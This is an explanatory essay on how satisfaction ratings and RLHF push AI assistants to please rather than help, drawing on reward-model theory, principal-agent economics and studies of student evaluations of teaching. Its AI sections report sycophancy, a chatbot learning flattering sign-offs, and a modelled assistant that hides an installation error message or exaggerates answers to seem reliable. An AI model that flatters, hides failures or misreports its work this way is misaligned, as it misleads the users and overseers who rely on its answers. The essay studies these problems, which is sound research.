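# Satisfaction ratings as an incentive for AI systems to please rather than help

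## How satisfaction ratings come to train AI systems

A satisfaction rating is a score, vote or thumbs-up that people give to report how pleased they are with a service. Students rate courses at the end of term in what universities call student evaluations of teaching. Passengers rate drivers, clients rate freelancers, and users of AI assistants rate the answers they get. Universities and platforms consider these ratings when deciding whom to keep or promote. AI companies use ratings more directly, by training their models partly on them so that the kinds of answer people liked become more common.

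Benefit is what the service did for the person, regardless of how pleased they were. It is slow and expensive to measure, which is largely why organisations collect satisfaction ratings instead. Benefit and satisfaction often go together. A clear explanation, for example, both pleases and teaches. When they don't, anyone whose work depends on the rating can raise it by pleasing people without helping them.

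A student writes a two-page proof, believes it is right, and asks a chatbot to check it. One step in the middle assumes the conclusion the proof is supposed to reach. The assistant can praise the proof, perhaps with a tip about notation, or it can point out the circular step. Pointing out the error would help the student more, but it is much less clear which reply would get the better rating.

One reason is that the student may be unable to judge the reply. Somebody who could spot the circular step would probably have fixed it already. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, point out that it takes expert mathematicians to catch the flawed proofs language models write. Raters have the same trouble outside mathematics. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, showed crowdworkers two replies to a user's misconception, one that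 corrected it and one that agreed persuasively. The workers, who had no way to look anything up, tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The student may also rate the help too early. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta trains the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. The student would then be rating the help days before getting the marked homework back. A hindsight rating, which the rater gives after seeing or being shown what followed from the advice, could take the mark into account.

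The student may also want something other than benefit, such as reassurance or finishing by midnight. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of a Meta chatbot's messages would get a heart from the user. The model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. An expert rater would help with errors the student can't see, and a later rating would help with judgements made too early, but neither would do much when a person wants reassurance and gets it.

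### From raw text to rated answers

Training a chatbot begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. It learns to do so through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models.

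Ratings usually enter after that as preference data, which record the answer a rater preferred out of two or more. A rater might see the student's proof with two possible replies and pick one. People can't rate everything a model might write, so developers use these records to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate an answer.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns pairwise choices into a ranking. Each answer gets a score. The probability that a rater picks the first answer over the second is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first score minus the second. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible,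 but the fit is rough. A reward model that Nie and colleagues trained on data up to December 2024 agreed with annotators on about 75% of pairs from stored chats and 65% from live ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the chatbot. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No human needs to look at these answers, because the scores are predictions of what people would have chosen.

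Training on these scores can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the reply that praises the flawed proof and 40% prefer the correction. The formula then scores the praise about 0.4 higher, which fairly reflects the split among raters. But a procedure that always keeps the higher-scoring of two otherwise equal replies will keep the praise every time. How far training goes in that direction depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly it pushes a model toward highly scored answers. A simple way to vary this pressure is to have the model write N answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. Sharma and colleagues raised N from 1 to 32 in one experiment.

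Developers also limit the influence of ratings. Han and colleagues, like many others, added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Ratings are also seldom the only reward signal. OpenAI says its signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers.

### Who does the rating

Traditionally, the raters are paid annotators, who stand in for the people the system serves. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes how crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, chose the more helpful of two replies as if they had written the request themselves. An annotator who reads the student's proof has no pride invested in it and may therefore be a fairer judge. But this detachment is also close to the standard complaint about annotators,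 which Han and colleagues make, that people who follow a company's guidelines may not care about the things everyday users care about.

Thumbs and hearts come from users, who have a real stake in the answer, but these ratings are rare and skewed. Only about 0.1% of the messages in Han and colleagues' data received a heart, often as a friendly way to end a chat. Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer and not to a chatbot's clarifying questions, so a model trained on thumbs favours long answers over useful questions. They therefore kept annotators' preferences as the main reward and used thumbs only to help select training examples. OpenAI, by contrast, added thumbs data as a reward signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too sycophantic.

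Public leaderboards collect votes on AI answers. On Chatbot Arena, the best known, a visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and chooses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right one is better, a tie, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which removes brand loyalty from the vote but does nothing about flattery in the answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) recounts how the site grew from an academic project into one of great importance in the field. Much of its influence presumably comes through developers who want a high rank.

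Language models increasingly score answers in place of people, often against a written rubric. The reward model behind Claude 2 already combined human judgements of helpfulness with AI judgements of harmlessness, according to Sharma and colleagues. An AI judge has no vanity, but people still choose the rubric's criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that criteria such as supportiveness or empathy can end up rewarding agreement.

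Human preferences are still used in training. In an August 2026 summary of Claude Opus 5's training text, Anthropic lists preference data from reinforcement learning. On its transparency pages, Anthropic (2026) states that the training mix for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback, and that post-training aims at the values in a written constitution. Ratings are therefore one of several inputs to training, and their share probably differs a good deal between companies.

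### Sycophancy and warranted agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the situation called for correction or qualification. Agreement is warranted when the user is right or the preference is theirs to have. An assistant is not being sycophantic when it tells the student that a sound proof is right, or when it goes along with the student's preference for proofs by contradiction. Counting every "yes" as sycophancy would wrongly include these cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the same distinction by first establishing whether the user's claim is valid, refuted, contested or a matter of faith or values, and only then considering how the model responded.

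Researchers still disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that it is a significant problem, but they agreed much less on its definition. On a scale from −3 to +3, they gave unwarranted praise an average of 1.74, but deference through tone or avoidance of criticism only 0.21. So most of them would object to a reply that calls the flawed proof brilliant, but many would accept a friendly reply that never mentions the circular step, though it leaves the student just as wrong. The definition also affects which models look sycophantic. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark, SycEval, and the least on another, ELEPHANT, because SycEval measures giving in to factual objections and ELEPHANT measures social validation.

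In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that the word "sycophancy" implies calculated insincerity for personal gain. They also object that the studies they reviewed did not measure how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic replies, and they suggest the term "agreeableness bias" for such studies. Most researchers still use "sycophancy", but without implying a motive. Ye and colleagues treat it as a pattern in outputs, regardless of its cause. That definition is sensible here, especially because researchers still disagree about how much of the pattern ratings cause.

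The way models respond to flawed proofs is also changing. In 2025 Petrov and colleagues gave models competition theorems altered to make them false, and the best model, GPT-5, went along with the falsehood 29% of the time. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues asked models to prove false claims drawn from recent research. As of August 2026, none of the 168 responses from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra claimed to have done so, though the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes still did. Both tests ask a model to prove something false, and a model that never makes that mistake may still be too kind about a proof the user wrote.

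### Lenient marks, charm and inflated scores

Three more terms from research on rated people may have counterparts in AI. One is grading leniency, which means giving higher marks than the work deserves. An AI assistant does the equivalent when it approves a user's weak work. Sharma and colleagues asked five assistants from 2023 to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. Comments on the same piece were more positive when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. The parallel is inexact because a lenient teacher's mark can go on the student's transcript, whereas a lenient chatbot leaves the student with only a mistaken belief about their work.

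Ingratiation means using favours, flattery or displays of warmth to win a good rating, as when a driver offers free bottled water. The closest equivalent in an AI assistant is flattering the user. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot partly to attract hearts, its tone became more positive and bubbly, and when they gave hearts too much weight, it began repeating sign-offs like "Bye! Sending Love!"

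Rating inflation is a rise in scores that is not matched by a rise in satisfaction or quality. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback climbed steeply while quality did not. A reward model's scores can also climb without better answers. This seems to have happened with the twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot, which a reward model scored higher in 70.7% of comparisons even though engagement (roughly, how many people used the chatbots and how much) fell. The team afterwards treated a win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement is not the same as satisfaction or benefit, so the episode shows that two imperfect measures diverged, but not that users were worse off.

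Chen and colleagues followed fourteen pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. They attribute the rise mainly to higher standards among voters. If AI scores inflate, the source is probably the reward model, since human voters are becoming harder to please.

### Choosing to please and being selected for pleasing

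Training on satisfaction ratings makes the kinds of reply that score well more common. If replies that praise flawed proofs score above replies that correct them, praise becomes more common, whether or not anything in the model represents the rater, the rating or the flaw. In contrast, a teacher who marks generously in the weeks before the evaluation forms go out makes a decision, even if only half-consciously. The teacher knows roughly what the work deserves, expects a softer mark to help, and could do otherwise. A chatbot can come to say "Bye! Sending Love!" without such a decision. Users often sent hearts in response to a fond goodbye, so goodbyes scored well and the chatbot produced more of them.

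This difference affects what counts as evidence. Researchers can ask a teacher or a driver why they did something, and can look for people who noticed the incentive and resisted it. For a model, it is more useful to examine which answers it produced during training and which of them scored higher. This kind of selection can also reinforce only what the model already writes occasionally, so it cannot reinforce praise for the flawed proof if none of the sampled replies contains any.

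The distinction between choosing to please and being selected for pleasing is not perfectly clear. A university that renews only its best-rated lecturers also selects for pleasing, even if each of them teaches exactly as they think right. People also make decisions when training AI systems. Han and colleagues, for example, chose how much weight to give to hearts and tried three settings. Selection doesn't rule out strategy either. Some early writing on AI safety treated sycophancy as deliberate or deceptive, and a capable model might well work out what its raters like, but ratings can push a model toward flattery even if it has no such strategy.

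## Formal models of an agent rewarded by ratings

Economists modelled workers whose pay depends on someone else's judgement long before companies trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings. Building such a model requires stating exactly when a worker earns more by pleasing the rater than by helping, so we can then ask whether AI training meets the same conditions.

### Work that the rating misses

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) try to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer could measure some of the output. They consider a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, test scores measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for high scores leads teachers to spend more time on what the tests cover.

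In the simplest case, where the measure is accurate and the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction comes from the worker's costs and equals the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose an extra hour of measured work is worth 1 but displaces half an hour of unmeasured work worth 3 an hour. The best bonus is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the employer should discourage the measured work. If doing more of one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the best bonus is larger than B₁.

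The best bonus can also be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a job that is worthless without the unmeasured part, when the worker has no preference, apart from pay, between spending an hour on one task or the other. Any bonus would then draw all of the worker's effort to the measured task. They assume that workers will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide their effort as the employer asks.

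A language model faces trade-offs similar to those of a worker dividing a day between tasks, because a reply has limited room and a training update that makes praise more likely makes other replies less likely. An assistant that has had only supervised fine-tuning may already correct some mistakes, which is roughly comparable to a worker's willingness to work without a bonus. A fixed wage would correspond to training without ratings. The case for leaving ratings out is weaker where developers can measure benefit directly, for instance when a computer can check a proof.

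Kotchen and Love (2004), in *Grades, Course Evaluations, and Academic Incentives*, model a similar problem at a university. In their model, a professor can get better evaluations by preparing classes more carefully or by giving higher grades. Preparation takes time away from research, but giving higher grades doesn't. The professor limits how much to raise grades out of concern for the students, who study less when good grades come easily.

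In the worked example, all quantities run from 0 to 1. If the university gives evaluations and research a weight of 1 each, the professor sets the average grade at 0.67 and spends 0.67 of the working time on teaching, and students spend 0.33 of their time studying. If the university triples the weight on evaluations, the average grade and the teaching time both rise to 0.80, but study time falls by 40%, to 0.20. The evaluation score rises from 0.33 to 0.60, so a dean who saw only that score would think the change a success and would not know that students were studying less.

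Teaching effort can even fall when evaluations count for more. This can happen only if each further rise in grades reduces study time by sufficiently less than the one before. The professor then raises grades a lot and uses the time saved for research. Kotchen and Love admit that this is an extreme case. If the university fixes the average grade, the professor can no longer improve evaluations by raising grades, and in their model more weight on evaluations then always increases teaching effort.

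The two most important assumptions are that leniency improves ratings and that it takes less effort than good work. The second fits AI training well. An assistant that lacks the mathematical ability to find the circular step in a student's proof can still praise the proof. AI training doesn't automatically include a counterpart to the professor's concern for the students, but developers can add one, such as a separate reward for correctness.

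### Raters with opinions and interests of their own

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a worker who distorts information to please a supervisor. A firm wants the worker to find something out and relies on the supervisor's subjective judgement of the result. A report that matches the supervisor's own opinion looks like careful work, so the worker shades the report toward that opinion. This can happen even if the supervisor isn't vain, because the firm has to reward something to get the worker to make an effort. Prendergast shows that the firm may do better to give up incentive pay to get honest reports.

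Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a firm can get a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully by using what they call integrity contracts. Prendergast's result therefore depends on the firm using a simpler contract. Rewarding an AI system based on ordinary preference data is about as simple as a contract can be, since the data record only which answer the rater preferred.

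The yes-man problem arises only when an evaluator has little to go on except an opinion and the worker can guess what that opinion is. A chatbot often doesn't have to guess, because the user states the opinion in the prompt, as when a student asks it to check a proof and adds that the proof is surely right. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment also had little to go on, since they couldn't look anything up. The assumption that evaluators have little besides their opinions fits much less well when a rater can run the code or consult an answer key.

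A supervisor presumably wants the right answer, but customers may not. In the model in *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002), feedback from customers who share the employer's aims improves decisions, especially if those customers are well informed. When their aims differ, as they do with many public benefits, feedback can make things worse, and the employer may be right to restrict complaints.

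Customers complain only about errors that hurt them. A claimant who is wrongly refused money will complain, but one who wrongly receives it will keep quiet, so an official who wants to avoid complaints is safest approving everyone. Prendergast (2003) shows in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* that agencies may respond by ignoring even legitimate complaints and delaying decisions too long, and that these apparent failings can be efficient.

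Refusals by chatbots fit this model closely. Someone who wants help with a harmful request has a reason to give a refusal a low rating and no reason to report an assistant that complies. The flawed proof example fits less well, because false praise hurts the student. But the student doesn't know this when rating the reply, so they don't complain either.

### How training amplifies agreement

The workers and officials in these models figure out which behavior is rewarded. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) does not assume this and studies selection alone. It defines an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief conveyed by the user's message. This definition excludes unearned praise for work that contains no false claim.

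Suppose that before RLHF a language model agrees with the false belief in a share p of its answers. Training then looks for the answer probabilities that maximise

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

Here β is the optimisation pressure, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger β is, the smaller the penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities. The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

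To see what this does to sycophancy, suppose that all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all correcting answers earn d less. Relative to the correcting answers, each agreeing answer then gains a factor of e^(βd). The agreeing answers started with a total share of p and the correcting ones with 1 − p, so after training the share that agrees is

p' = p·e^(βd) / (1 − p + p·e^(βd))

A gap of d = 0.5 is modest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula it means that about 62% of raters prefer the agreeing answer. The effect on the trained model depends heavily on β and p:

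| Starting share p | Reward gap d | Share after training, β = 1 | Share after training, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | −0.5 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

With the same raters and starting model, stronger pressure turns occasional sycophancy into the usual behaviour. In the second row, the model almost never agrees with the false belief before RLHF, so training has little to amplify. But at β = 10, even a starting share of 0.01 would rise to 0.60. In the last row, raters tend to prefer the correction, and the same pressure nearly eliminates sycophancy.

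Real rewards vary within each group. Shapira and colleagues' general result replaces the single factor with two averages: m₁, the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, and m₀, the same average over the correcting ones. The change in the share is then

p' − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z is the rescaling factor, p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀. Everything on the right is positive except possibly m₁ − m₀. So sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, that is, when agreeing answers are over-represented among the highly rewarded ones. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is torn between agreeing and correcting.

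Under weak pressure, m₁ exceeds m₀ whenever agreeing answers earn more on average. Under strong pressure, the highest-rewarded answers count for much more, which can reverse training's effect on agreement. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, an exceptionally charming one, earns 2. Corrections earn more on average, and at β = 0.5 training lowers agreement from 0.30 to 0.28. At β = 4, the high reward for charming answers raises agreement to 0.95. A developer who tested only weak pressure would wrongly conclude that stronger training also lowers agreement.

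Choosing the highest-rated of N answers has a similar effect. If every agreeing answer is rated above every correction, the chosen answer agrees whenever at least one of the N does. When a single answer has a 30% chance of agreeing, choosing from four raises that chance to 76%. When the chance is 1%, choosing from 32 raises it only to about 28%.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement only if the reward already contains one. Shapira and colleagues trace this preference to the preference data. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can make the scores of the two kinds of answer differ. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the score difference for each such pair is the logarithm of the ratio of raters who chose the agreeing answer to raters who chose the correcting one. If the formula fits the raters, the average of these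 differences equals the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers.

Because the averaging uses log-odds, a few corrections that raters find overwhelmingly better can outweigh a mild, widespread preference for agreement. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its score is about 0.1 below the corrections' average.

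The bias in this account favours whatever the user believes, so collecting prompts from both sides of a debate doesn't cancel it. Raters might prefer the agreeing answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users would produce more sycophancy than annotators' choices.

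The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, which no developer has. Shapira and colleagues separately tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken suggestion. For each question, they produced 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. A language model wrote these answers under instructions to agree or to correct, so the figure may differ for answers that assistants write unprompted.

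The gap predicted how selection would affect sycophancy. On questions where agreement scored higher, choosing the best answer from a larger set increased sycophancy, while on the other questions it made the answers less sycophantic. So ratings can push the same assistant toward flattery on some questions and toward honesty on others. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would prevent training from increasing existing sycophancy.

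Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model an AI system as an agent with beliefs. The agent learns from feedback but can't represent the difference between approval and accuracy. When flattery earns approval, the agent takes this as evidence that flattery is accurate and keeps flattering. Small changes in reward may have no effect on such an agent until they cross a threshold, whereas in Shapira and colleagues' formula every change in the reward gap changes the amount of sycophancy. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should change what the agent can believe. That advice depends on their central assumption that the system acts on a fixed and faulty model of its raters, and ordinary RLHF does not require a system to have such a model.

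### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also reward the wrong behaviour without having any preference for agreement. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) assume that raters want the right outcome but see only part of what the AI system did. The raters form a belief about the rest and tend to choose the behaviour they believe was better. In one example, an assistant tries and fails to install software on a user's computer. It can leave the error message on the screen or redirect it to where the user won't see it.

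Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. A user who sees the error message knows the result is worth −5. A user who sees nothing might think there is an 80% chance the assistant left the computer alone and a 20% chance of a hidden failure, for an expected value of −1. The user therefore prefers the assistant that hid the message, although the installation failed in both cases.

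Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, and when each situation always looks the same to the rater, RLHF favours whatever looks best given the rater's beliefs. If the resulting system is worse than the truly best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the system's work by more than they would overestimate the best system's, as when the system hides the error message. In overjustification, the system gives up some real performance to keep raters from underestimating it, for instance by filling the screen with logs to prove that it did the work.

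The problem disappears if raters know exactly how the system behaves and reason perfectly, because they could then rate it correctly without observing it. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. Developers could also try to model what raters believe and correct for it. This sometimes recovers what the raters value, but in other realistic cases the comparisons don't contain enough information to do so, even if the developers know the raters' beliefs exactly.

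The main assumption, that raters see only part of what the AI does, often holds in AI training. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing the web pages ChatGPT consulted. The assumption fits even better when an assistant works through a long task in the background and reports back at the end. Proof-checking is a borderline case. A student who asks an assistant to check a proof can read the whole reply, but if the assistant claims to have verified each step, the student can't tell from the reply whether it did.

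### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

The raters in Lang and colleagues' model reward behavior that they misjudge. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that sycophancy can appear even when nobody rewards agreement. In their model, a company wants users to think that its assistant is as reliable on their topic as its advertising suggests, although it is less reliable. The user starts with an estimate of some quantity, which the assistant combines with its own evidence to form an honest estimate. During training, the company sets the rule that turns the assistant's honest estimates into answers. The user knows this rule, sometimes checks an answer against the truth, and then judges how likely it is that the answer came from a source as reliable as the one advertised.

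If users check every answer equally often, the company does best by making its assistant exaggerate rather than echo the user. A highly reliable source gives its own evidence a lot of weight, so its answers are often far from the user's starting estimate. A less reliable source should stay closer to that estimate. Answers far from the estimate therefore look like a sign of quality, and a weaker assistant can imitate them by exaggerating.

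In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, the advertised source gives its own evidence a weight of 0.97, while the actual assistant gives its own a weight of 0.30. Suppose a user expects a diet to have no effect, and the assistant's honest estimate is a loss of 2 kg. By their formula, the best answer for the company is 3.6 kg if users never check, 2.4 kg if they check a quarter of answers, and 2.1 kg if they check all of them. Checking reduces exaggeration but never removes it, because a very small distortion brings almost no penalty when a user checks and still makes the assistant look a little more reliable.

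The result changes when users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Each check tends to hurt the weaker assistant, whose answers are usually further from the truth. Answers close to what the user already thought therefore become more valuable to the company, because they attract fewer checks. In the numerical example, the chance of a check is zero for answers that match the user's expectation and rises toward a quarter for very surprising ones. The company's best rule then moves about 85% of the assistant's honest estimates toward the user's view and exaggerates the rest.

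The model depends heavily on the company choosing its training with its reputation for reliability in mind. It also requires users to know the rule the company chose and draw the correct conclusions from it. RLHF doesn't directly optimise for a company's reputation, but uneven checking could also affect ordinary ratings. A rater who looks up only surprising claims will miss more of the mistakes in agreeable answers. An assistant that is unsure of the truth would then get higher ratings by agreeing, even if the rater dislikes flattery and penalises every mistake they find.

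Exaggeration under equal checking also depends on the answers being estimates, which can be more or less bold. For questions with two possible answers, Cheng and Reshidi cite an earlier result by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro, in which concern for reputation is enough to produce conformity. Suppose 80% of the proofs that students submit are sound. A perfect checker would approve 80% of them, but an honest checker that gets 30% of verdicts wrong would approve only 62%. It could look more like the perfect checker by approving more proofs, including flawed ones.

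Cheng and Reshidi's model also implies that sycophancy should vary by topic. It should be weaker where the assistant is nearly as reliable as advertised, and also where the assistant has almost no information, because it would then have to exaggerate to appear informed. They cite research in which language models adopted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. Shapira and colleagues' formula could also explain that result, because a model that is less certain about law has a larger p(1 − p), which gives training more room to shift its answers. A better test would be to remove any reward for agreement. Training should then stop adding to sycophancy on Shapira and colleagues' account, while on Cheng and Reshidi's the incentive remains as long as users check only the answers that surprise them.

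## University studies of ratings, learning and lenient grading

*Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation* (Stroebe, 2020) traces students' satisfaction ratings of their teachers to two psychologists of the 1920s, Herman Remmers and Edwin Guthrie, who meant them as private feedback for the teacher. Administrators soon began using them to decide on pay and promotion. The share of colleges collecting the ratings rose from 29% in 1973 to 94% in 2010, by which time they were usually the deans' main source of information about classroom teaching.

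That practice makes sense if students give higher ratings to the teachers who teach them more. If they don't, it rewards the wrong teachers and may tempt teachers to grade leniently in order to get good ratings. The evidence that ratings track learning poorly is much stronger than the evidence that they make teachers lenient.

### Ratings and exam results

Comparing ratings with grades in ordinary courses reveals little about learning, because students choose their teachers and teachers mark their own students. Researchers therefore look for large courses split into sections, where different teachers cover the same material and all students take the same exam. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, the sections with higher average ratings should also have higher average exam scores.

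For decades, the standard view was that students learn more from teachers they rate highly. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled 67 studies of this question and reported an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and learning, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (2017), Uttl, White and Gonzalez argue that the average was that high mostly because of small studies. Two studies from 1953, with five class sections each, found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. With so few sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and journals prefer significant results, so the small studies that get published tend to report strong relationships. The largest study in the collection, with 190 sections, found a correlation of 0.04.

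Uttl and colleagues gathered 97 studies and found an average correlation of 0.23 between teachers' ratings and students' learning, which fell to 0.12 after they corrected for the excess of strong results among small studies. Some course sections start with better students, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the 34 studies that adjusted for students' ability or earlier knowledge. The corrected average was −0.06, with a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.07.

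They conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated, but this conclusion depends on those 34 studies. Across all 97 studies, the correlation is 0.12, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.21, which excludes zero. Still, a correlation that small would mean that ratings account for only 1% to 2% of the differences in exam results between sections. A dean who promoted teachers based on their ratings would be choosing almost at random with respect to exam results.

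Stroebe also reports a later analysis, by Uttl and other colleagues, of researchers' commercial ties. The average correlation was 0.58 in the 15 studies where at least one author had ties to a company that sold rating systems, and 0.18 in the other 82. Older studies also found much stronger correlations than newer ones, so commercial interest may not explain the whole gap.

One of the largest newer studies comes from a French university where all first-year students take the same six courses. Students can't choose their section teachers, and Boring, Ottoboni and Stark treat the assignment as good as random in *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*. Stroebe reports an average correlation of 0.04 between ratings and final exam results across 1,177 sections.

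At least one careful study found a larger correlation. In *Do course evaluations truly reflect student learning?*, Beleche, Fairris and Marks (2012) studied a course that ended with a common, centrally marked test. They linked each student's test result to that student's ratings, whereas most studies have only section averages. Uttl and colleagues list the correlation as 0.21 across 82 sections, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.41. This is the best recent evidence that students can tell, at least a little, who is teaching them well. But the test came at the end of the course, and the relationship looks different when researchers wait longer to measure learning.

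### Ratings and later courses

A teacher can raise exam results by drilling students on likely questions, and the students may remember little of the material a year later. Grades in later courses that build on the material are a better measure of how much the students benefited, provided that students don't choose either their teachers or the later courses.

The US Air Force Academy meets both conditions. Its registrar assigns students to sections of compulsory courses at random, except that women and recruited athletes are spread evenly. Everyone who takes introductory calculus, including future humanities majors, must go on to take further mathematics, physics and engineering. Each calculus professor marks a single exam question for all students, so nobody can be generous to their own section.

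Carrell and West (2007), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, analysed the records of 10,534 students. They estimated how far each calculus professor's students exceeded or fell short of expectations in calculus and then in later courses. Professors whose students did better in calculus tended to rank higher in student ratings (a rank correlation of 0.36), but those whose students did better in later courses tended to rank lower (−0.31). The professor who ranked last on later results had the sixth-best ratings.

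The differences between professors were small, however. A standard deviation measures spread, and in a bell-shaped distribution moving up by one takes somebody from the middle to about the 84th percentile. Having a calculus professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's marks by only about 0.05 standard deviations, both in calculus and later. Effects that small are hard to estimate precisely for individual professors. Scores on all six rating questions that Carrell and West report were negatively related to later results, but only three of the six relationships were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the direction of the relationship is more certain than its size.

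Carrell and West suspect that good calculus results went with poor later ones because less experienced professors taught more strictly to the exam, which all the professors saw in advance. Consistent with this, students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus and better afterwards. Carrell and West also consider whether students who did badly in calculus did better later because they worked harder to make up for a weak teacher.

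Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2010), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, a more typical institution than a military academy. They studied students who entered in 1998, when the university randomly assigned each student to a class for every compulsory course. All classes in a course had the same syllabus and exam. Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective, judged by their students' marks in later courses, received overall ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. As at the Academy, teachers differed little in effectiveness, and one standard deviation raised students' later marks by only about 0.09 standard deviations. When Braga and colleagues instead judged effectiveness by marks in the teacher's own course, more effective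 teachers received higher ratings.

They also checked whether students were making up for bad teachers. Adjusting for each student's grades in earlier courses barely changed which teachers looked effective. This makes that explanation less likely at Bocconi, but it doesn't establish what happened at the Academy.

These results don't contradict Beleche and colleagues, whose test came at the end of the course. At both the Academy and Bocconi, ratings also went up with results in the teacher's own course. Students seem to have some idea of how well a teacher is preparing them for the current exam, but much less idea of how well the teacher is preparing them for later courses. *Evaluating Methods for Evaluating Instruction* (Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto, 2007) also used grades in later courses. Braga and colleagues summarise it as finding that students are generally unaware of the value of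 what they have learned. Students in that study were not randomly assigned to teachers, so better students may have sought out particular teachers.

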